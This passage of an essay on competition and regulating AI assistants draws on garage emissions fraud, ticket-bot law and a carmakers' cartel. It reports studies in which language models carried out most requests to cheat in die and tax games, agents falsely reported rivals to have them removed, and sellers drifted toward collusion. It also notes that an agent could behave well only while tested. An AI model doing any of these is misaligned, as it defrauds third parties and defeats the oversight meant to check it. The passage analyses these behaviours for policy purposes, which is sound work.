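A rough calculation shows why this may not have been enough. If a garage earns $1,100 a year from a Jeep owner and failing her car makes her 11% less likely to return, that costs the garage at most about $120 a year, before counting any repair work the failure brings in. Ten wrongful passes would be worth about $1,200. A one-in-fifty chance of losing its licence would deter the garage only if the loss cost it more than $60,000. Cheats presumably ran a higher risk than the average garage, but many of the penalties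 were only suspensions.

All the sanctions that Bennett and colleagues list fell on garages, so the drivers who wanted the passes had little reason to stop asking for them. If the law punished only the developers of AI assistants, they would be in the same position as the garages, because users could keep looking for a developer willing to break the rules.

The stricter test seems to have worked better than the audits, at least against the extra leniency that came with competition. It made a pass harder to fake, so garages had less to offer customers who shopped around. Landlords could similarly confirm each applicant's salary with the employer or the tax office. A forged payslip would then be useless to Mara, and an assistant willing to forge one would have no advantage over one that refused.

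These findings don't contradict Dewatripont and Tirole's result that competition leaves ethics unchanged, because that result requires flexible prices. An honest garage in New York couldn't compensate customers with a cheaper test. An earlier version of their work also predicts more misconduct where a fixed fee is higher, but Bennett and colleagues found no clear difference between garages on either side of the boundary between the $27 and $11 fee zones. The fee may have mattered little because the repairs were worth much more.

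### Can firms afford to be honest?

In this case, garages cheat to please their customers. Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition can also spread misconduct that merely saves a firm money. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct but will give up less money for it when they are poorer. A firm that cuts its costs unethically can charge less, which lowers the market price and its rivals' profits. Honest owners then become less willing to give up profit to stay ethical.

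Suppose a shoe factory owner is willing to give up a tenth of her profit to avoid employing children, and hiring only adults costs her 5,000 a year. If her profit is 100,000, she will give up as much as 10,000, so she hires only adults. If competitors who employ children push her profit down to 30,000, she will give up only 3,000, so she starts hiring children too, though the share she is willing to give up hasn't changed. Dewatripont and Tirole reach a different conclusion partly because the firm in their model puts the same value on ethics however much it earns.

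Shleifer applies the idea to five practices that people often blame on greed:

- **Child labour.** Factories that hire children can undercut the others, and families whose children work can outbid families whose children don't.
- **Corruption.** An importer who bribes a customs official to reduce his tariffs can sell more cheaply than one who pays in full.
- **Executive pay.** Shareholders compete for managers who can talk up the share price, even if those managers add nothing to profits.
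- **Manipulated earnings.** Companies that exaggerate their profits can raise money more cheaply and buy competitors with overvalued shares.
- **Commercial activities by universities.** Income from sport and commercial research helps a university compete for staff and students.

He doesn't claim that all of these are harmful. For some families, the alternative to child labour is hunger.

Corruption is the closest parallel to an assistant that breaks the law for its user. Shleifer distinguishes two kinds of bribe. People who have to pay a bribe for something they are already entitled to, such as a permit, have a reason to complain to the police. But when a bribe cheats the government of money it is owed, both sides gain and neither will report it. The emissions test is like this second kind, since the driver and the garage are both content and the people who breathe the exhaust don't know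 about the deal. If an assistant understated its user's taxes, nobody involved would have a reason to complain either, whereas a landlord who discovered a forged payslip would have one.

Shleifer doubts that the usual remedies work. Customers may disapprove of child labour, but most want cheap shoes. Campaigners can shame a rich brand such as Nike more easily than a factory that barely breaks even. He also thinks governments usually fail to stop competition that lowers costs, especially where they have limited power to enforce the law.

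Yet he concludes that competition probably improves ethical behaviour in the long run. Competition drives innovation and growth, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both through what people buy and through better law enforcement. He adds that as people grow richer, their ethical views tend to become less tribal.

"Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?", an essay by Andrei Shleifer, argues that competition pushes firms to cheat but also makes societies richer, and that richer societies demand more ethical conduct. This is plausible for child labour, which governments in developed countries ban. It is less reassuring about AI assistants, because the benefits of growth arrive over decades and a company can copy a rival's product in months. Wealth doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, either. New York was one of the richest places in the world when its garages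 were passing cars that should have failed emissions tests. The essay relies on examples and reasoning and doesn't measure either effect, so it can't show which would be stronger in a particular market.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Many people obey rules even when nobody would catch them, because they would feel bad about cheating. If Becker's condition includes this moral cost, m, a person breaks a rule only if the gain exceeds the expected sanction plus m:

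G > p × F + m.

Delegating to a machine may reduce m. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. All of them saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

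Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to report for them. In the first experiment, with 597 Americans, honesty depended heavily on how they gave the instructions.

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| **Participants reported the rolls themselves** | 95% |
| **They wrote a rule for each possible roll** | About 75% |
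| **They chose example data to train the program** | About 50% |
| **They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"** | About 15% |

A second experiment gave people the choice of whether to delegate. About half did so, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

The researchers' explanation is that someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out the lie. The 15% depends on a strict definition, because only the end of the dial marked "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so the other six settings counted as at least partial cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

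Most people don't use a dial to instruct an assistant. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some dishonesty, a similar share to the group that wrote rules. They didn't ask for significantly more dishonesty from a chatbot than from a human agent. These results are probably a better guide to how people would use today's assistants than the 15% figure, though a request such as "get me the flat, whatever it takes" is somewhat like setting a dial.

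The agents' responses differed more than the requests did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Many of the people refused and reported honestly, even though they could lose the bonus.

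The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Participants also wanted slightly less of their income declared when they wrote instructions to a machine (82.9% on average) than when they wrote to a person (85.0%).

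Warnings helped. The easiest kind for developers would be a general reminder about honesty in the model's standing instructions, since it would cover every task. GPT-4 responded well to such reminders, but in the die game the three newer models still mostly cheated when asked. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's request, but developers would need a different ban for each kind of fraud. Later models have replaced all four, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

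Neither game punished cheating. The die appeared on the participant's screen, so the researchers knew the true result, but they paid according to the report. In the tax game, participants kept whatever they didn't declare. With p × F at zero, only the moral cost deterred cheating, and it was enough to keep 95% of those who reported their own rolls honest. The results therefore describe what may happen without enforcement, but they don't show how many people would ask an assistant to cheat if they could be fined for it. The sums were also tiny, and larger ones may make people more careful or more tempted.

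In one supplementary experiment, which was closer to a market, participants chose an agent after seeing each candidate's past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This suggests that some customers will choose assistants that cheat if they can see which ones do so successfully and nobody punishes the customer or the assistant. However, after trying the options, 74% of participants in both the die game and the tax game said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

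### Enforcing rules among competing agents

Companies that give their agents a goal such as profit may get conduct they never asked for. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated sellers whose instructions the researchers repeatedly revised to increase profit. Total profit didn't rise significantly, but by the third round of revisions each seller's profit was closer to what it would have earned under a monopoly. The sellers also kept their prices steadier and shared the profits more evenly. Competition law generally punishes agreements between sellers, not high prices that arise without one, so this isn't clear evidence of law-breaking.

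According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), Syrnikov and colleagues found that curbing this kind of collusion took strict enforcement. But enforcement requires someone to notice the violation, and regulators can't watch every agent. Competitors are well placed to notice violations and have a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to falsely accuse rivals.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in three simulated markets. Agents promoted products on social media in the first, competed to give the answers chatbot users preferred in the second, and fished in a shared lake in the third. All agents received written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. They could report one another, and an agent the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

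Half of the agents were well behaved. In one version, the other half had instructions to win at all costs. In another, the researchers had trained the other half on bad advice or insecure computer code unrelated to these markets. Both kinds of misbehaving agents broke the rules more often than the well-behaved agents did.

The simplest system removed any agent that a competitor reported, and misbehaving agents used it to get rid of honest rivals. Specially trained agents did this in the advertising and chatbot markets although nobody had suggested it. On the lake, agents told to win at all costs made so many false reports that most of the fishing fleet was gone within three rounds.

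Ye and Steinhardt then tried systems in which a small language model checked the reports. One of them also removed anyone whose report turned out to be false. Another gave each agent a reputation ρ, which determined how much its reports counted:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed, f the number it rejected, and k the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report reduces this to 1/3, a second to 1/6 and a third to about 1/10, while one confirmed report would have raised it only to 3/4. An agent therefore can't make up for a steady stream of lies by mixing in some accurate reports.

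The table shows how well each system singled out rule-breakers when half the agents had instructions to win at all costs. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| System | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove anyone reported** | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| **Check each report first** | 3.38 | 5.07 | 1.24 |
| **Check, and remove false reporters** | 1.73 | 3.87 | 1.62 |
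| **Check, with reputations that fall faster after each false report** | 3.25 | 3.93 | 1.91 |

Simple checking did best in two of these markets. The reputation system was more dependable across all the kinds of misbehaviour Ye and Steinhardt tried, coming first or second in 11 of 12 combinations. Removing false reporters sometimes worked very well, but it also punished honest agents for occasional mistakes.

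The New York garages responded to the amount of competition, but raising the number of agents from 16 to 64 made no significant difference to how often they filed false reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may benefit an agent whenever it can file them, or that the models weren't sophisticated enough to adjust their strategy.

The scores measure whether a system removed the right agents, so they don't show whether the threat of removal made any agent obey the rules. An agent told to win by any means might keep cheating until the system caught it. The penalty also fell only on the agent, because Ye and Steinhardt did not simulate the company behind it. A real company could launch a replacement under another name the same day. Removal would deter that company only if replacing an agent were slow or expensive, which it might be if agents needed a licence to operate, as New York's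 garages do.

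## Do caps need regulation to survive, and what could it require?

A single developer may be able to keep a cap without help, as Volvo has kept its speed limit. But landlords' inboxes will still fill up if other developers' assistants are uncapped. A cap meant to protect other people therefore has to cover most of the market, and no developer can arrange that alone.

In the race for the flat, Mara and Jonas each gain 1 by lifting their own cap, whatever the other does, so both lift it and end up with 1 instead of 4. The main argument for regulation is that a legislature can limit both assistants at once. This need not override anyone's wishes, because both tenants might vote for the rule, as Schelling's hockey players might have voted for helmets. The National Hockey League began requiring helmets in 1979, but only for players who signed their first professional contract after that summer.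 Veterans could still play without one, and the last player to do so retired in 1997.

### Where a rule isn't needed

A cap that almost never binds can usually survive without regulation, because few customers notice it. Spending locks don't need legislation either, because people want them and buy them. If a rental website can count applications and block the twenty-first, the city doesn't need to regulate the assistants that send them.

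A rule would be unjustified where an assistant's work leaves nobody else worse off, as in Mara's search for migraine triggers. Regulators should therefore limit only particular activities, such as contacting landlords. They can count contacts but have no way to observe an assistant's effort.

Harm to a competitor isn't a sufficient reason for a cap either. Every applicant who gets a job harms the applicants who don't, and legislators rightly tolerate this because employers benefit from the competition. The better reason is that caps reduce waste, since without them the two tenants spend 8 instead of 2 searching for the same flat. The city is still better off without the rule if running it costs more than the 6 it saves the tenants plus the value of any time it saves the landlords.

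### A limit built into the product

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system gets the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Carmakers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic slowing. Drivers can override the system by pressing harder on the pedal. They can also switch it off, though it comes back on when they next start the car.

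Speed assistance resembles a law-following design more than a cap, because it applies the legal limit and does nothing on a stretch of autobahn that has none. Heavy lorries do have a cap, since EU rules require limiters that hold them to 90 km/h and that the driver can't override. Britain requires the same limiters, even though its legal limit for lorries on motorways is 60 mph (97 km/h). A haulage firm that fitted limiters on its own would deliver later than its rivals, but the requirement removes that disadvantage by applying to every firm.

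If a limit on assistants is meant to stop a race, it has to work like the lorry's, with no override, but a limit that protects users from accidents or bad habits can include one. Suppose every assistant started with a limit of twenty messages, which the user could lift with a click. That would help people who never wanted four hundred messages sent in their name and don't look at the settings. It wouldn't end the race for the flat, because Mara would still gain 1 by lifting the limit, and the click takes no effort.

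### A rule on what users do

A legislature can regulate how a product is used instead of regulating the product itself. American ticket sellers limit how many tickets each person may buy for popular concerts, and professional resellers have long used software to get around this. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to circumvent the technical measures that enforce such limits. The Act leaves ticket sellers and artists to set the limits and gives those limits the force of law.

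For years the Act had little effect. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Brings First BOTS Act Case Against Online Ticket Brokers*, a law firm's commentary, calls it "somewhat dormant" until the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought the first case in January 2021. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026), that was the only enforcement before President Trump issued an executive order on the subject in 2025. The FTC then sued the broker Key Investment Group and, separately, Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against another broker, Elite Events, is dated 27 July 2026.

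The FTC alleges that Elite got around purchase limits for more than 2,400 events. For one Metallica concert with a limit of six tickets, it used 75 accounts to buy 277, at $50 to $270 each, and resold them for $100 to $400. The settlement sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but Elite and its two owners have to pay only $300,000 because they can't afford the rest. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution puts Elite's alleged purchases since July 2022 at more than 100,000 tickets, so the payment comes to less than $3 a ticket. The owners also have to stop using multiple accounts, which may well cost them more than the $300,000. In 2025 they felt safe enough to boast in a television documentary about using circumvention software.

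The case against Key Investment Group shows how hard it is to check compliance with a per-person limit. The FTC alleges that the company and its associates used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts to buy over 107,000 tickets in fourteen months. For a Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, they allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. That averages fewer than six per account, so a seller that checked accounts one by one might have found nothing wrong.

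The defendants replied that they don't use bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case, because the Act applies to "any person" and its text doesn't mention bots. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, but its reading suggests how a rule on use can outlast the technology that prompted it. A person who told an AI assistant to open fifty accounts would presumably break the law in the same way as one who hired fifty people to open them.

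A private limit with legal backing also needs someone who wants to enforce it. CelebrityAccess' *Ticketmaster Seeks Dismissal Of FTC Ticketing Case* (2026) reports that the FTC and seven states accuse Ticketmaster of ignoring brokers' violations to collect up to $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024. Ticketmaster denies the allegations and argues that the Act covers only resellers. *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge let the case proceed on 28 September 2026. A rental website that earned money from each application would have a similar reason to overlook tenants with several accounts.

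### A price on excess

Robert Frank, an economist who studies positional spending, has long proposed replacing the income tax with a progressive tax on consumption. Each household would pay tax on its income minus its savings and a tax-free allowance, at rates that rise steeply for the biggest spenders. At a rate of 100%, a family that wanted a €200,000 extension would have to pay €400,000 including tax, and might settle for a smaller one. Its neighbours would do the same, so if the family's house was the biggest in the street before, it still would be.

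No large economy relies on a progressive tax on spending today. India and Ceylon introduced such taxes in the late 1950s and soon repealed them.

Frank's tax would hardly affect an assistant's search, which may cost a few euros in computing. A charge on the messages themselves would affect it and, unlike a fixed limit, would still let people with a strong need lift the cap. Lifting the cap is worth 4 to Mara and costs her an extra 3. A charge of 1.5 on uncapped searches raises that cost to 4.5, so she and Jonas both stay capped. But if the flat is worth 20 to her because her sick child has to live near the hospital, lifting the cap is worth 8 and she pays the charge.

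A rich tenant with no sick child could also pay the charge. Frank would answer with a rate that rises with spending, and a city could tie the charge to income. The charge would also have to rise as uncapped searches got cheaper. If an uncapped search cost 1.5 instead of 4, it would cost Mara only 0.5 more than a capped one, and the charge would have to exceed 3.5 to deter her.

### Permission for rivals to agree

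AI developers could try to agree on a cap among themselves without legislation, as the makers of fast cars and motorcycles did, but competition law may forbid such an agreement.

The closest precedent concerns diesel exhaust. Many diesel cars carry a tank of AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and more thorough cleaning uses more of it. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) records that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of these tanks and the distance between refills from 2009 to 2014. According to the Commission's statement, as published by EUbusiness, the companies thereby removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust beyond the legal requirement. The Commission treated this as an infringement "by object", which means it didn't have to prove any effect on the market.

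The fines came to €875 million, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. *The car emission cleaning cartel*, an analysis by the law firm Ashurst, notes that the Commission had never before treated collusion on limiting technical development as a cartel.

In BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the company says that it consistently built larger tanks than the working groups had agreed. It was still fined close to €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

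If AI developers agreed that no assistant would send more than twenty messages, they would be promising, as the carmakers did, to do less for their customers than they could. Their purpose would be more respectable, because they would be trying to reduce a nuisance, while the carmakers' agreement led to more pollution. European law can accept that defence. It exempts an agreement that brings benefits, passes a fair share of them to consumers, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. In 1999 the European Commission exempted washing machine makers who had agreed to stop selling their least efficient models, because the lower electricity use and pollution outweighed the higher prices.

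A cap on searches for flats might pass this test, because the customers whose assistants it limits would be better off, but a cap on searches for migraine triggers would fail it. A cap that benefited only landlords, and not the customers, would be hard to defend.

American law is less receptive to such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. It held that defendants can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, which is more or less what the developers would have to claim. American broadcasters had a voluntary code that limited the minutes of advertising in each hour of television, but they gave up those limits in 1982 after the Justice Department sued. Congress can make exceptions, and in 1990 it gave broadcasters a three-year antitrust exemption to agree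 on guidelines about violence. An exemption for AI developers would make a joint cap legal, though each developer would still be tempted to abandon it.

Rivals can cooperate in some ways without an exemption from competition law. In its letter on the diesel case, the European Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue the carmakers for standardising the neck of the AdBlue tank, or for setting minimum quality requirements that each could exceed. It also did not object to their common position on future emissions laws, provided they did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market. AI developers could similarly agree on how an assistant reports its limits and lobby together for a legal cap, but they couldn't jointly apply the cap before it became law.

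### When the cap becomes law

If their lobbying succeeds and the city limits each household to twenty applications a month, a law-following assistant needs no cap of its own. Its developer then loses no customers to law-abiding rivals.

Only some caps can become law. A legislature can enact a budget b, for example by forbidding a twenty-first application. But it can hardly forbid Mara to want a better flat than the adequate one, so it cannot enact the ceiling c in min(U(a), c), which would make her assistant stop at an adequate result. Under a budget alone, the assistant still picks the best plan that remains, which gives it a reason to look for loopholes.

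A cap enacted in law also depends on customers continuing to choose assistants that follow the law. Suppose the cap costs a firm 1,000 euros on each of a hundred tasks a year, and the penalty for ignoring it is 20,000 euros each time. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the firm loses money on average by ignoring the cap, as in the earlier example. If the chance is 3%, the expected penalty is 600 euros, so the firm gains an average of 400 euros per task, or 40,000 euros a year.

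To collect that money, the firm needs an AI henchman. In the earlier comparison, a careful henchman was worth only 4,000 euros a year more than a law-following assistant. If this firm has the same illegal opportunities, the poorly enforced cap raises that advantage to 44,000 euros a year. A henchman bought to get around a message limit will also forge a payslip. Every enacted cap makes following the law more expensive for the customer, so a legislature that can't enforce a cap may do better not to enact it.

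It may also be unclear whether the limit is among the laws assistants are supposed to obey. *Law-Following AI* considers it much more important that AI agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking. Breaking a city's limit on rental applications is closer to jaywalking. If developers left such limits out of their assistants' training, enacting them would achieve little.

Where the rule does apply, it applies to every assistant at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change the law's meaning for every law-following AI, and suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such cases first. A ruling with that reach could help enforce a cap. If a court held that "expressions of interest" count as applications, it would close the loophole for every assistant in the city, but a mistaken ruling would spread just as fast.

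### How could a government require law-following?

If caps come to depend on law-following, the next step is to protect law-following itself. *Law-Following AI* considers duties for anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. A developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, while a company that offers a henchman to the public might be liable even if it had been careful. Some of the article's proposals take effect before an agent does harm, and others take effect afterward.

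A regulator could test an AI agent before deployment and permit its use only if it reached a minimum score for law-following. O'Keefe and colleagues are most enthusiastic about this for agents in government, where penalties after the event deter least. They are unsure about it for private companies, where a system like the approval of new medicines could hold back innovation and intrude on personal liberty. A lighter rule would require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

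Tests of this kind work well for a message limit because the tester only has to count messages. But an agent that recognises the test can keep to twenty messages during it and send four hundred afterwards, so logs from ordinary use would be better evidence than a test.

The law can nullify what a henchman achieves, as when a landlord ends a lease that a tenant got with a forged payslip. Courts could also set aside government orders that came substantially from henchmen.

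If caps are enforced by nullifying contracts, it matters who has the right to cancel. Suppose Mara got her flat with her three-hundredth application and pays her rent on time. Her landlord has no reason to end the lease. The applicants she displaced do, but letting them challenge it would leave every new tenant in the city insecure. Nullification seems better suited to fraud, which has a definite victim.

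**Access to computing.** The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers and usually sit in large data centres. Chips could have a built-in mechanism that blocks any agent without a certificate of law-following, much as Apple's hardware lets the company control which apps people install on an iPhone. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that can't prove it follows the law, perhaps with an ID certifying that it met a minimum standard in tests. An agent would be much less useful to its owner if it couldn't book, pay or file anything with the authorities.

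Controls on chips would work better against a campaign to take over a market, which needs a great deal of computing, than against four hundred messages to landlords, which a modest model on a home computer can write. The controls also carry a risk that fines don't, because whoever issues the certificates can decide what everybody's assistant may do, and could use that power to impose rules that no legislature has passed.

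### Can a weak rule be worse than none?

A badly designed rule can reduce the restraint it is supposed to secure. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a paper by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari that first circulated in 2025, presents a theoretical model in which weak safety rules can be worse than none. It uses no data on actual regulations. In the model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a second, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. Each decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

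Regulation can reduce safety when it sets a low minimum that applies mainly to the specialist. Suppose, for illustration, that without regulation the first company does 30 units of safety work and the specialist adds 20, for a total of 50. A new rule then requires the specialist to bring the total up to 40. The first company can now do nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the full 40, and the product ends up less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues also find that stronger standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other's share of the work.

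The result applies only partly to caps. Both companies in the model invest in safety voluntarily because a safer product earns more. Customers don't pay more for a cap that only spares other people a nuisance, so most developers have no voluntary effort to withdraw. The result fits law-following better, since some customers want an assistant that keeps them out of legal trouble. If a legislature made only the businesses that deploy assistants responsible, the developers of the underlying models might leave the work to those businesses. That is a reason to regulate developers too, rather than to avoid regulation.

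A weak legal cap could also do harm by replacing a stricter custom. If developers had been stopping at ten messages and the law allowed twenty, some would start to treat twenty as the proper number.

### Who decides what is enough?

Governments have limited positional competition before. For centuries, European sumptuary laws restricted who could wear silk, fur or certain colours. Legislators defended them as a check on ruinous spending, which is close to Frank's argument for a tax. But the laws generally allowed people of higher rank more finery, so they also protected the existing social order. England repealed its dress laws in 1604, after people had widely ignored them for decades.

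The same cap can also affect people differently. Suppose a well-paid tenant has a 20% chance of success with each application and a single mother on benefits has a 2% chance. If each sends twenty applications, the well-paid tenant has a 99% chance of at least one offer and the single mother has a 33% chance. These figures assume landlords' behaviour stays the same, and without a cap both tenants would face more competition from others. Still, a limit on attempts is hardest on people who need many of them. A legislature is a better place to argue about this than a company's product team, but the people with the most to lose may have little influence there.

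Established companies have more influence, and they might welcome a cap. A limit on how many customers an assistant may approach hurts a newcomer that has to introduce itself much more than a firm that everyone knows. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that rules tend to last when they have both moral supporters and supporters who profit from them, as Baptists and bootleggers both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales. A cap on assistants could easily attract both kinds of supporter. Legislators could guard against this by setting an expiry date, so that supporters have to justify the cap again after a few years.

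Someone would have to revise the limit regularly, because the right number changes as flats become scarcer. The number also depends on the city, since twenty applications may be plenty in one and far too few in another. It also matters whether the law limits applications per account or per person. A limit per account encourages people to open more accounts, as the ticket cases show, while a limit per person requires every applicant to prove who they are, so honest tenants lose some privacy.

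### Leakage

Some people will get assistants that the rule doesn't cover, either from developers in other countries or by removing the restrictions from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If the purpose is to protect landlords from too many messages, the cap still works very well. Suppose 10,000 households are looking for flats. If they all send 400 messages, landlords receive four million. If 99% keep to 20 and 1% send 400, landlords receive 238,000, which is 94% fewer.

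It protects other tenants less well. The 1% now send a sixth of all messages, so if flats go to households in proportion to the messages they send, that 1% get a sixth of the flats. Everyone else can see how they did it, so more households are likely to do the same unless the city prevents it.

A rule on how people use assistants is harder to evade than a rule on how developers build them. A foreign developer can ignore a law about how to build assistants, but Mara lives in the city, and so do the landlords and probably the people who run the rental website. The city can punish her for a hundred applications no matter which assistant sent them.

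Companies that compete across borders are harder to restrain. If one country capped how far its companies' assistants could pursue market share, foreign rivals would take the business, as they did from Japan's carmakers. Each government would be in Mara's position, better off if every country had a cap but tempted to lift its own.
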